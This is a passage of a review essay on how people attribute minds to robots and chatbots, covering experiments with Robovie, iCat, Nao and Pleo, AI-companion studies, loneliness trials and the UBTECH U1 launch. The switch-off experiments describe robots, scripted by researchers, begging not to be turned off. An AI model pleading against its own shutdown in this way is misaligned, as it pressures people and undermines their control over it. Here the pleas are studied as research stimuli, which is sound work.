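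The test had no human control, because an explanation such as motor calibration sounds absurd when applied to a person. It also can't show whether knowledge of robots weakens the tendency, as Epley's theory would suggest. The 17 participants familiar with robots scored slightly lower (36.69 against 41.50), but that gap could easily be chance. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska validated a revised version in two further studies in *The Intentional Stance Test-2* (2021).

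Whether people perceive a mind in other robots also depends on circumstances. *Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) reviewed 155 empirical studies and found that people attributed mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans, though this ordering seemed to depend on how socially the machine behaved. The person's age and motivation also mattered, as did the robot's behaviour, appearance and identity. These findings fit Epley's theory fairly well, since the theory includes both the person's motives and the robot's humanlike features. But the review also found conflicts between what people report about robots' minds and what their own behaviour or brain activity suggests, so a study's result can depend on which measure the researchers used.

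### Perceived mind and companionship

In an experiment from October 2026, Banks and Li tested whether perceiving a mind in a machine makes it seem better company. They recruited 46 people at places such as fairs, shops and a museum, and had each of them chat for 15 minutes with Jackie, a character on the companion app Replika. Before the chat, a randomly assigned half read that Jackie simulated social functions without any mind or emotion. The rest read that Jackie had a warm personality and offered meaningful connection based on deep mind and emotion.

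Afterwards participants rated Jackie's potential as a companion on two scales. One covered feeling in step with Jackie, and the other covered whether the exchanges could inspire or improve them. Describing Jackie as having a mind raised ratings on the first scale (p = .04), an effect the researchers class as medium. It made no detectable difference on the second (p = .57), where it accounted for less than 1% of the variation. For the two scales together, the description was associated with roughly 14% of the variation (effect size 0.14). Participants remained sceptical overall, and three of the four group averages were significantly below the midpoint.

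These results are fragile. With only 23 people in each group, a few unusual participants could have changed them. The description also may not have worked as intended. When participants described Jackie in their own words, the two groups mentioned signs of a mind about equally often (p = .75). Later checks found differences in the expected direction, but they were not significant. The minded description also presented Jackie as a source of warmth and connection, so it could have raised the ratings without changing anyone's view of Jackie's mind. Only two of the participants regularly used an AI companion, so the experiment concerns first impressions.

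Participants who believed before the chat that AI could feel tended to rate Jackie higher for being in step, while those who believed it could plan and judge tended to rate Jackie higher for inspiration. Each link accounted for 11 or 12% of the variation after allowing for the overlap between the scales. But the researchers didn't assign these beliefs at random, so something else about the participants might explain their ratings. Loneliness barely affected either link. This is only weak evidence against Epley, who claims that lonely people are more likely to anthropomorphise in the first place.

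Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, studied people who already had such relationships by reanalysing a survey of 467 adults in the United States and Britain who used AI for social purposes. They sorted the respondents statistically into five groups. All averages below are on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Group | Share of users | Feeling in step with the AI | AI's perceived capacity to feel |
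|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 6.69 | 3.94 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 5.46 | 3.36 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 4.28 | 3.43 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 2.87 | 1.69 |
| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.57 | 1.13 |

Even the most attached users did not, on average, agree that their AI could feel. Sahandi and Banks conclude that deep companionship doesn't require people to attribute a mind to the AI. Their best evidence is the intimate-casual group, whose members felt quite close to their AI but mostly doubted that it could feel. The average of 3.94 is weaker evidence, because it suggests ambivalence and could also come from a mix of firm believers and firm sceptics. The survey measured only whether users thought the AI could feel, so some may have believed that it could think and plan without feeling anything.

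### From social behaviour to belief

People can behave socially towards a machine without believing it has a mind. The reported outrage of Weizenbaum's secretary, for instance, doesn't show that she thought ELIZA understood her. A diarist would be just as angry if someone read her diary, without believing that the diary understood anything.

People who describe a robot in mental terms may not believe it has a mind. Suppose two people watch the robot iCub look towards a ball, and both say that it wants the ball. One means this literally, while the other finds it a convenient way to talk about a complicated machine. Both will predict that iCub reaches for the ball next, so we can't tell from their words or predictions which of them believes it has a desire. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, notes that few studies of people and robots explicitly test whether people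 believe robots have minds. Marchesi's slider, for instance, measures whether people prefer a mental or a mechanical explanation of a robot's behaviour.

A better test keeps the machine's behaviour the same and changes what people believe about it. Schechtman's *Media Inequality* describes an experiment in which participants held a text conversation with a computer that gave scripted replies. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a program and others that they were talking to a person in the next room. Those who thought they were talking to a person showed many more of the behaviours people use to establish a relationship. Belief therefore made a large difference to how participants behaved, and they did not simply carry their human habits over to the computer. The experiment doesn't isolate belief in a mind, though, because a person in the next room could also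 gossip about the participants, take offence or meet them afterwards.

Researchers can also ask people outright whether a robot has a mind, preferably with an option for "it behaves as if it did". Koban and Banks suggest that people may deny a machine's mind because they are embarrassed at having treated it socially, and their yes-or-no question left "a mind" undefined. Still, about half their participants said that Ray had a mind, which suggests that not everyone who talks to a robot is privately sure it has none. Choices that cost people money would help to separate those who believe a robot has a mind from those who are only being polite. If someone gives up money to spare a robot pain, when nobody is watching and nobody else benefits, it is harder to explain the choice as a polite habit.

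## How people treat robots in experiments

Researchers studying how people treat robots usually put a robot in some kind of trouble and observe whether people care. Being kind to the robot usually requires little, such as a few seconds' delay or a dull task, and sometimes requires nothing at all.

### Robovie in the closet

In 2007, ninety children in Seattle each spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a Japanese humanoid robot, and then saw a researcher shut it in a closet. According to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*, the psychologists got the idea from a closet scene in a film they had watched together. *Robovie, You’ll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012) describes the session. Robovie shook hands, showed the child an aquarium, asked for help moving a ball out of its way, and asked for a hug, which 94% of the children gave. It then played a guessing game with the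 child until a second experimenter interrupted and told it to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie objected that this was unfair and hurt its feelings. At the closet door, it said it was scared of the dark.

The study included thirty children in each age group, and the researchers controlled Robovie remotely. A later 50-minute interview covered what Robovie was like and what people owed it. When the interviewer suggested that someone at a computer had been operating the robot, 81% of the children disagreed.

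| Child's answer | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robovie can be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% | 77% |
| Robovie has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% | 60% |
| Robovie was right that stopping its turn was unfair | 90% | 100% | 73% | 88% |
| It was wrong to put Robovie in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% | 54% |
| A person cannot own Robovie | 13% | 20% | 10% | 14% |
| A person cannot sell Robovie | 17% | 12% | 3% | 11% |
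| Robovie should be allowed to vote | 53% | 27% | 20% | 33% |
| Robovie should get paid for teaching all day | 50% | 50% | 24% | 42% |

Most children thought Robovie could be a friend, and most thought a person could own it. These results imply that more than 60% of the children accepted Robovie as a possible friend without ruling out that somebody might own it, which is not how people think of human friends.

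The children's answers also put Robovie between a person and a tool. Nearly all (98%) said it would be wrong to put a person in the closet in a similar situation, and all said it was fine to put a broom there. Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test. A child had to call the act wrong, say it would be wrong even in a country where everyone did it, and give a moral reason such as fairness or harm. About Robovie's treatment, 31% of the children met all three conditions, compared with 74% for a person.

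The fifteen-year-olds were the most sceptical on every question in the table. The researchers tested no adults, so the trend might continue with age or reverse.

Kahn and colleagues doubt that the children were only playing along, as an audience does with characters in a play, partly because the children kept to their views through a long interview that sometimes challenged them. They also cite an experiment by Rachel Severson, a member of their group, who asked children aged 7 and 10 whether they had to pretend that a robot dinosaur could feel their touch. Children who attributed such abilities to a stuffed dog were pretending, but those who attributed them to the robot were not.

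A more serious weakness is that every child heard Robovie protest. It told them its feelings were hurt, in words the researchers had written, so a child who credited it with feelings may simply have believed what it said. A second group who saw Robovie go quietly into the closet would have shown how much the protest affected the children's judgements. The children also gave up nothing by making those judgements. Hardly any of them spoke while the experimenter was putting Robovie away, though it is hard for a nine-year-old to contradict an adult in a laboratory.

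### Switching off a robot that pleads

In *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had adults in Eindhoven play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with a movable face. Most of the participants were connected with the technical university there. The robot gave either clever or poor advice, and it was either polite or pushy. Written instructions had warned them that they would have to switch the robot off themselves afterwards, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever.

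In one experiment, a robot called iCat begged to stay on when participants were told to switch it off. They did this with a dial that slowed the robot's speech as it turned, like the computer being shut down in the film *2001*. All 38 participants whose results the researchers analysed switched the robot off. They took an average of 34.5 seconds with the clever, polite version, 11.8 seconds with the pushy version that gave poor advice, and about 15 and 18 seconds with the other two. People spent most of this time waiting before they touched the dial, then turned it in only a second or two.

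Only eight people met the clever, polite version of iCat, and their times varied widely. Bartneck and colleagues advise great care with the results. They timed people from the order to switch the robot off until the dial reached its end, so the times include any spent politely letting the robot finish its sentence. Since iCat begged in all four versions, the experiment cannot show whether begging made any difference.

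In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?*, Horstmann and colleagues (2018) compared how people treated a robot that objected to being switched off and one that did not. They analysed data from 85 people, nearly all students, who spent about ten minutes planning a week and answering questions with Nao, a small humanoid robot. Nao joked and talked about itself with half of them and kept to the task with the rest. A researcher then said over a loudspeaker that the data were being saved and added, "If you would like to, you can switch off the robot." With 43 participants, Nao cried out that it was scared it would not brighten up again and asked them not to switch it off.

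Of the 43 people who heard the robot's plea, 13 left it on, compared with 1 of the 42 who heard no plea. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 14 people who left the robot on could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had a free choice, two wondered whether it would go on interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised.

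Those who did switch Nao off also took longer if it had pleaded, 10 seconds on average instead of 4.7, this time measured from when the robot finished speaking. The delay came mainly from people who had met the businesslike Nao, who waited 14.4 seconds after its plea, compared with 6.2 seconds for those who had met the chatty one. Horstmann and colleagues had predicted the reverse. Their result also fits poorly with Bartneck's, since people in Eindhoven took longer to switch off the more agreeable robot. Both findings rest on small groups in which a few very slow people could have raised the average, so neither is good evidence of whether friendliness protects a robot.

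The Nao robot's chattiness made no detectable difference to whether people left it on. People who had met the chatty version liked the robot better, and those who liked it better felt somewhat more stress afterwards.

### Watching a robot suffer

Showing people a video of someone mistreating a robot is easier than having them do it themselves, and Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012) took this approach with the toy dinosaur Pleo in *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*. Forty volunteers saw Pleo purr and babble when a person was affectionate, and cry and choke when a person tortured it, according to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*. The torture video raised their physiological arousal, left them with more negative feelings, and made them report concern for the robot. Volunteers who had played with Pleo for ten minutes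 beforehand reacted no differently from those who had never seen it.

*Faces of Emotion* reports a later experiment in which 62 people also felt worse after watching a video of someone torturing Pleo than after watching a friendly one. That makes the basic result fairly dependable. It is less clear what the result means, since choking noises are unpleasant whatever makes them. In a brain-scanning study by Rosenthal-von der Pütten's group, people watching a human or Pleo being mistreated showed similar patterns of activity in areas linked to emotion, though the response to the human was stronger.

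In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 201 people to watch one of three videos, each about 35 seconds long. In the first, a person broke the legs off a six-legged "spider" robot. In the second, people kicked over a two-legged robot, and in the third, they shoved and taunted a humanoid. Average self-reported anger was 3.04 for the spider, 4.19 for the two-legged robot and 4.12 for the humanoid. Guilt was also higher for the two-legged robot than for the spider. The difference in guilt between the humanoid and the spider did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the researchers claim that guilt was higher for the humanoid.

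The written comments may be more informative than the ratings. Some people who watched the spider treated the damage as an engineering test, and one wrote that it "can't feel any pain, so it's no big deal". Others felt sorry for it and called their own reaction irrational. As the robots became more humanlike, people wrote less about damaged property and more about the character of the person doing the damage. But the three videos showed different kinds of abuse, so the robots' appearance may not explain all of this change. *Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also describes 201 people watching these types of robot, probably the same people, so its similar conclusion about humanlikeness is not a replication.

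Disapproval of the attacker might also explain a result that seems to conflict with the Robovie interviews. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, showed people 16 clips of abuse and found no significant difference between their moral judgments of abusing a robot and abusing a human. Few of them can have thought that a robot suffers as much as a person, but they may have found someone who kicks a robot for fun just as nasty as someone who kicks a stranger.

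In experiments for her doctoral thesis, which she defended in 2024, Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University in the Netherlands asked people to shake a robot. Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy* reports that the robot sometimes did nothing and sometimes made a pitiful crying sound or enlarged its eyes, and that people felt guiltier when it responded. International Business Times' *People Will Feel Sorry For Robots That Make Pitiful Noises, Researcher Finds* adds that when people could do a boring task instead, they were more likely to choose it if the robot made pitiful noises.

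People gave up little, however, and may have done so partly to escape the noise. Wieringa, quoted in Radboud University's *can you feel sorry for a robot*, warned that companies could make money from robots that manipulate people's compassion.

*Poor Thing! Would You Feel Sorry for a Simulated Robot?*, from a group at the University of Manitoba, gives evidence that people may empathise more with a physical robot than with a simulated one. Films may therefore understate how strongly people would react to a robot in the room.

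### Soldiers and vandals

Outside the laboratory, behaviour towards robots can be more extreme in both directions. Menne, who ran three experiments on emotional reactions to social robots, mentions media reports of people honouring military robots with funerals. Soldiers send some of these robots to deal with bombs. Unlike Robovie and Nao, bomb-disposal robots have no face and do not beg, so any attachment to them presumably comes from the danger soldiers have faced with their help.

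When soldiers hold a funeral for a bomb-disposal robot, they take some trouble over it, and no experimenter has asked them to. But a funeral is also a group activity, and it may express relief, dark humour or loyalty to the unit as much as grief for the machine. It also doesn't show that the soldiers would have protected the robot. Armies use these robots so that a machine, and not a soldier, is next to the bomb if it goes off, and someone who mourns the robot may still have sent it without hesitation.

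In Mountain View, California, a drunk man attacked a K5, a security robot made by Knightscope. Bartneck and Keijsers mention the case and explain why people are unlikely to bully robots in a controlled experiment. Participants usually know that somebody is watching, and have often been told what to do, so experiments probably overstate how gently the public treats robots. Children can be rough with robots too. Takayuki Kanda, one of Robovie's developers, co-wrote a 2015 conference paper on the problem, *Escaping from Children's Abuse of Social Robots*.

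Popular Science suggests that hitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot that vandals wrecked in Philadelphia in 2015, might have fared better if it could have begged for mercy. The experiments give this only modest support. In a group of sober participants, mostly students, about three in ten left Nao on when it pleaded not to be switched off. Every participant in the iCat experiment switched the robot off despite its pleas.

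### Concern, obedience, surprise and property

Obedience to the experimenter best explains the Eindhoven result. Everyone there was told to switch the robot off, and everyone did. Horstmann and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which all the participants followed an instruction to destroy a small crawling robot with a hammer, though most giggled or laughed as they hit it. People who interacted with the Nao robot were only invited to switch it off, and some declined. On average, they rated the invitation about halfway between a request and a free choice. The robots and participants also differed between the experiments, so the wording of the request may not fully explain the different results.

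Participants could also have left Nao on out of obedience. After hearing "you can switch off the robot" and then "please do not switch me off", they might have gone along with the later request. Or they could have guessed that the experiment was about the plea and tried to do what a nice person would do. In either case, they need not have believed that the robot was frightened.

Horstmann and colleagues favour surprise as the explanation for the long pauses after the businesslike Nao's outburst, and it fits well. A machine that has been recording answers for ten minutes suddenly says it is afraid, and the listener needs a moment to work out what is going on. Surprise is a much less convincing explanation of Bartneck's result, because begging is no more surprising from a polite robot than from a pushy one. It also doesn't explain why people left Nao on for good, and only one of those people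 mentioned surprise.

Reluctance to damage property can't explain why so many more people spared Nao when it pleaded, since the robot and its switch were the same in both groups. However, Nao said it was scared that it would not brighten up again, and a cautious student could have taken this as a warning that the robot might not restart. Concern about property may also matter in the Eindhoven experiment, where people knew that the switch would erase the robot forever, because a program that plays Mastermind well is a greater loss than one that plays badly.

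The children's answers about Robovie are harder to explain as concern for someone's property. Putting a robot in a closet does not damage it, and none of the children objected to putting a broom in one. The interviewers also asked about an Earth with no people, only robots like Robovie, where visiting aliens decide to crush one for recycling. Although no human owner would lose anything, 79% of the children said this would be wrong.

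The remaining explanation is concern for the robot. Most of the people who spared Nao gave this as their reason, and it fits the choice of a boring task over shaking a crying robot. Some of the concern is probably real, but it was too weak to stop 30 of the 43 people who heard Nao plead from trying to switch it off. People can also feel concern while considering it irrational, as some viewers of the spider video did.

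People can also feel concern for something without treating it as a friend, as when someone stops to help an injured pigeon. In these experiments, people responded mainly to signs of distress, and brief acquaintance with the robot made little difference. Spending ten minutes with Pleo did not change how viewers reacted to seeing it tortured, and a friendly conversation with Nao did not make people more likely to leave it on.

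Perhaps ten minutes is too short for a friendship to form. Participants in these experiments could not have confided in the robot for months, kept visiting it after the novelty wore off, or turned down a better model. The children who said that Robovie could be their friend were making a prediction after a quarter of an hour. To test that prediction, a researcher could let people live with a robot for a year, then have that robot and an identical but unfamiliar one plead with them in the same words. If people gave up more to spare their own robot, even with its stored data safely backed up, the difference would be hard to attribute to distress, surprise or the price of the machine.

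## Relationships with companion robots and chatbots over time

Researchers have to follow people for weeks or months to find out whether a first response to a machine grows into a friendship. Most have done this with chatbots, which are cheap and store every conversation. Far fewer have studied robots in people's homes, so much of the evidence below applies only indirectly to companion robots.

### Self-disclosure and growing closeness

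Many of these studies use social penetration theory, which the psychologists Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor developed in the 1970s to explain relationships between people. They argued that people become close by gradually telling each other more about themselves. Two new colleagues might begin with films and holidays, and move on to money worries or a divorce only if those earlier conversations go well. Each disclosure makes the next one easier when the listener takes an interest and does not use it against the speaker.

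This theory only partly fits chatbots. A user can tell a chatbot about her divorce, but it has no experiences of its own to share, and any past it describes is invented. But people may confide in a chatbot sooner because it won't be shocked or repeat what they say to people they know. The theory therefore doesn't clearly predict whether closeness will grow.

Early studies had conflicting results. In 2021 the Dutch communication researchers Emmelyn Croes and Marjolijn Antheunis published a study in which 118 people talked to the chatbot Mitsuku seven times over three weeks. Most of the factors they measured that usually help friendships develop, such as liking for the chatbot and conversation quality, declined after the early conversations, and feelings of friendship stayed low.

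Interviews with users of Replika, which launched in 2017, suggested the opposite. Marita Skjuve and her colleagues in Norway, also for a 2021 paper, interviewed 18 users, many of whom described a relationship that began with curiosity and deepened as they confided more. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that many users in Skjuve's studies saw the chatbot as a source of friendship and emotional support, but some became strongly dependent on it and found it hard to stop using it.

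The two results are compatible. Croes and Antheunis asked people to keep talking to a chatbot they were given, Mitsuku, whereas Skjuve interviewed people who had chosen Replika and kept using it. Even if most people got bored and left, interviews with those who stayed would still contain many accounts of friendship. The programs also differed, since Mitsuku relied on hand-written patterns, like ELIZA. Both studies came before large language models made chatbots much more fluent, so neither is a good guide to how people will feel about current ones.

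### Four weeks with a new chatbot

Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, repeated the exercise with a large language model. They first surveyed 303 American adults who used Replika or Character.AI, a service where people talk to invented characters. Then 110 of these people began weekly conversations with an unfamiliar chatbot called Study Bot. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with brief instructions to be a companion and listen. From the second week, it could draw on earlier conversations. By the fourth week, 84 people remained.

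After each conversation, participants answered the same questions about Study Bot that they had answered about their own companion. The table shows how many points lower they rated Study Bot, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement in the conversation | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Attachment | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Depth of self-disclosure | 0.96 | 1.01 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
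| Intensity of the relationship | 0.92 | 1.17 | 0.95 | 0.81 |

The researchers emphasise that the gap narrowed from the third week. They fitted a curve to each of 22 measures, found this pattern in 16, and estimated that most of the gaps would close after a few more conversations. They conclude that in as few as four conversations, people can develop the kind of companionship they have with their own AI.

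This seems too strong, because the data mostly show a dip followed by a recovery. By week 4, engagement was back where it had been after the first conversation, and attachment was only slightly higher. Oddly, people were nearly as attached to Study Bot after one conversation as to a companion they already had. Hwang and colleagues call this a carry-over effect, meaning that people's ratings of their own companion strongly predicted their ratings of the new one. Perhaps some people warm to chatbots quickly, or answer such questionnaires generously. The intensity question, which includes whether the companion is irreplaceable, should be less open to this problem, and Study Bot still scored 0.81 points lower on it than people's own companions.

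Self-disclosure is the best evidence for the theory. The gap in depth fell from about one point to about half a point, which suggests that people told Study Bot more private things over the weeks. However, all the participants already used companion apps and 26 of the 110 dropped out, so someone who has never wanted an AI companion might react more like the people who talked to Mitsuku.

The researchers also used the survey to test a model in which users first form a view of what the AI can do, then have a sense of social contact with it, then engage and confide more, and finally become attached. Nearly every version of this chain fitted the data. But about half of the chains still fitted when the researchers swapped the middle two steps, and a survey taken at one moment can't show which came first.

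### What established users report

Studies of companionship have used so many different measures, from love to customer satisfaction, that their results are hard to compare. Banks (2025), in *Measuring Machine Companionship*, therefore built a questionnaire about the connection itself. She gave 44 statements to 467 people who used text-based AI socially, and kept the 12 that fell most clearly into two groups. Seven concern a purposeful, improving exchange, such as "makes me better", and five concern being in step with each other, such as "involves mutual care". People rated the Replika character Jackie on these two scales in the later experiment by Banks and Li.

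A second sample of 249 people gave broadly the same two groups, although one of the standard measures of fit was only adequate. The two scores were also correlated (0.70 in the first sample), so they may be less distinct than their names suggest.

If closeness grows with time, people who have had their companion longer should score higher. Banks found no detectable link between the scores and the companion's age, which averaged 19 months, though people who talked to their companion for more hours a week did score somewhat higher. The lack of a detectable link with age is some evidence against a simple model in which closeness keeps growing, but it doesn't refute it. Closeness might grow for a few weeks and then level off, and a survey of different people at one moment would miss that.

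The bonds people report don't depend much on what the product is for. Three-quarters of the companions in Banks's first sample were general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, and their users felt as much in step with them as users of dedicated companion apps did with theirs. *Digital Companionship* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 101 heavy users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika, interviewed 30, and found that some used ChatGPT as a confidant and some used Replika for help with writing. People formed deep attachments while denying that the chatbot had human qualities such as sentience.

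Sahandi and Banks, who sorted Banks's 467 users into five groups, also compared how connected and how lonely these groups felt. Group membership accounted for 34% of the variation in how well the AI met users' need for closeness and care, but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. The most attached group averaged 6.00 out of 7 for closeness and care, compared with 2.67 for the least attached. The 34% partly reflects how the groups were defined, because people who feel in step with an AI will naturally also say that it makes them feel close. The weak link with loneliness is more informative. A user can feel cared for during a conversation with an AI and still lack human company.

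### Teenagers

*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2025 Common Sense Media estimate that 52% of American teenagers interact with AI companions at least a few times a month. Teenagers are still learning how friendships work, so these relationships could affect them more than adults.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, studied what young people write about this on Reddit. They collected 895,600 posts from 260 communities, searched for words connected with attachment and overuse, and used a language model to pick out posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds. They took 17,053 quotations from 3,930 of these posts and sorted them into themes. In a check on 1,000 posts, about 95% of the posts the model labelled as written by teenagers were labelled correctly, but it missed about a quarter of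 the teenagers' posts.

Some writers described benefits. One said that practising romantic conversations with an AI had given them the confidence to tell a crush how they felt, and another had tried out different pronouns in a chat because it was less awkward than with a person. Others described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with people. One reported having a panic attack after waking to find the site down. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, even though they knew the chatbot was not real.

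These posts can't show how common such experiences are. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and overuse, and a teenager who used a companion app for a week and lost interest would have little reason to post about it. But the posts do show that people can feel guilt or distress even when they know a companion is artificial.

### Loneliness and dependence

Surveys can't easily show whether companion robots and chatbots make people less lonely, since lonely people may be more likely to seek them out. Researchers can avoid this problem by running experiments in which they randomly assign who uses a companion.

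The best-known study is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a trial by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text or with one of two voices, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. These assignments had small and mixed effects. The clearest pattern was that people who spent longer with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it, and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how long to spend, so heavy use may have been a result of loneliness as much as a cause. Because everyone used the chatbot, the trial can't show whether they would have been better off without it.

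*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a smaller trial that did include people without a companion. Researchers assigned 183 people either to chat with an AI companion every day for 21 days or to play word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Three weeks with a new companion seem to do little good or harm on average, though a trial of this size could miss a small effect.

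*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) instead tested the effect of giving up AI. Researchers paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI for two weeks or, as a comparison, one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely and spent more time with others. This is surprising because they used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. The researchers suggest that an assistant can displace human contact even when nobody uses it for company. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT how to fix a bicycle might otherwise have called a brother-in-law who knows about bicycles.

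This result may not apply to companions. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, and anyone who thinks of a chatbot as a close friend would probably refuse. Participants also knew which group they were in, so those paid to stop using AI may have made a point of seeing friends.

*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted less contact with people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. About a quarter of those who answered the second survey had stopped using chatbots, and the result held when the researchers excluded them. The researchers also adjusted statistically for the many users who never replied. But companionship was not assigned at random, so the chatbots may not have caused the lower well-being. For example, a user who lost a job during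 the year might have seen less of colleagues, felt worse and talked more to a chatbot as a result.

Loneliness and dependence also do not always rise together. One survey reviewed in *Irresponsible Counselors* identified a group of users who were less lonely than others but scored higher on problematic use. For these users, the companion may provide company and still be hard to give up, which is also true of some human relationships.

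### Companion robots in the home

Controlled studies of companion robots are rarer and mostly concern older people. In a 2013 trial in New Zealand, Hayley Robinson and her colleagues randomly assigned 40 care-home residents to spend time with Paro, a robot seal, or to join the home's usual activities. Over 12 weeks, loneliness fell among the residents who spent time with Paro, compared with the others. Paro cannot talk, so the benefit did not come from conversation with it. Some of the benefit may have come from the group sessions in which residents met the robot.

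ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, is a talking tabletop device with a screen and a moving, lamp-like head. It starts conversations with older people who live alone. New York State's Office for the Aging, which has given it to hundreds of residents, reported a 95% reduction in loneliness among users in 2023. But this was a public service, not a randomised trial. People who accept a talking robot and keep it switched on are likely to be those who enjoy it, and contact with officials asking about it may also have made them feel less lonely.

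Companies have begun to sell much more humanlike robots to the general public. On 30 June 2026, the Chinese company UBTECH launched the U1, a series of life-size humanoid robots with artificial skin. The prices in the table come from Gasgoo's *Starting from 119,800 yuan, UBTECH UWORLD U1 full-channel orders exceed 10,000* (2026), and the approximate dollar figures come from the Ukrainian site Finance.ua's *У Китаї стартували продажі людиноподібних роботів-компаньйонів за $146 тисяч*.

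| Model | Body | Price |
|---|---|---|
| U1 Lite | Partial torso | 119,800 yuan (about $17,650) |
| U1 Pro | Full body | 169,800 yuan (about $25,000) |
| U1 Ultra, female version | Full body, wider range of movement | 880,000 yuan (about $129,600) |
| U1 Ultra, male version | Full body, wider range of movement | 990,000 yuan (about $145,800) |

None of these robots does housework. According to Finance.ua, they are only for conversation and company, and run for two to four hours on a battery. The cheapest model is a talking upper body that costs roughly as much as a small car. UBTECH (2026) claims in its press release that the U1's language model can recognise more than 20 emotional states with over 90% accuracy. This figure means little unless readers know who judged the right answers and whether the faces and voices came from actors or from ordinary people at home.

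The company's order figures rose quickly. The first report, TechNode's *UBTECH-backed UWORLD's full-size humanoid companion robot secures 3,000 orders in eight days* (2026), appeared in early June. By the launch, the company's chief executive was announcing more than 10,000 orders, TechNode's *UBTECH unveils consumer humanoid robot U1, says orders secure 11,000* (2026) reported about 11,000, and the press release gave 13,361. All of these figures come from the company, and an order may be much easier to cancel than a purchase. They also don't show how many households want the robot, since a shop or hotel can order several.

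UBTECH's U1 series was due to begin deliveries on 16 September 2026, according to a headline in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报 (Securities Times), *优必选U1系列线上线下订单已超1.3万台，将于9月16日开始交付*. It is unclear whether UBTECH met that date. Even if it did, no owner could have lived with a U1 for more than a few weeks by early October, so there can't yet be any long-term evidence about it.

Predictions of how owners will get on with a U1 must therefore rely largely on chatbot studies. Banks chose text-based AI for her questionnaire partly because its properties may carry over to robots, whereas a robot's body makes it harder to generalise from robots to text-based AI. This is reasonable for self-disclosure, which depends mostly on the conversation, but less convincing for habits of use. A chatbot is available on its user's phone anywhere and at any hour, while a U1 stays at home, needs charging, and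 has to be explained to visitors. A body might also strengthen the bond, as Paro's soft fur may have done. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, expects robots to make up only a small share of the AI systems with humanlike traits in coming decades, and virtual friends to be much more numerous. He acknowledges that his estimates are speculative, but if he is right, chatbots will matter more than robots to Hanson's prediction that machines will be our friends.

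UBTECH has promoted the U1 with a promise that the robot will never betray its owner. Part of this promise could be checked, because the company says the robot encrypts its stored data and does not have to send it to the cloud. The rest depends on other people, including those who write the robot's software updates and those who decide how long to support it.

### When a company ends the relationship

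Several robots have already lost that support. Cynthia Breazeal, who predicted that people might feel they were friends with robots, founded the company behind Jibo, a tabletop family robot that went on sale in 2017 for $899. The company failed soon afterwards. In 2019, Jibo robots told their owners that the robots' servers would be turned off, thanked the owners for having them around, and danced. Someone at the company must have written this farewell, probably with kind intentions, but the owners were also hearing from a robot they had paid for that it would stop working.

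Moxie, a $799 robot for children, had a similar end. Its maker, Embodied, announced in December 2024 that it was closing because an expected investment had fallen through. The robot depended on the company's servers for conversation, so parents had to explain to children why it would stop talking. The company later released software that let technically skilled owners keep their robots running. Adults have mourned robots too. Knox and colleagues mention the ceremonies that people in Japan held for Sony's AIBO robot dogs after repair services ended.

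Chatbots can disappear faster than robots, because the owner has no body to keep. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older model GPT-4o from its main interface, and some users wrote about the loss as a bereavement. Manoli and colleagues recount that the company temporarily restored it after widespread complaints. A change of style alone can cause distress. One of the young people on Reddit wanted a character's familiar wording, emojis and excited punctuation back, although the account still existed.

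People lose human friends too, often with more pain, but a company can end thousands of relationships with companion robots or chatbots at once, for a reason unrelated to any of them. Knox and colleagues suggest that makers could plan for this, for instance by insuring the servers or committing to publish the software if they close.

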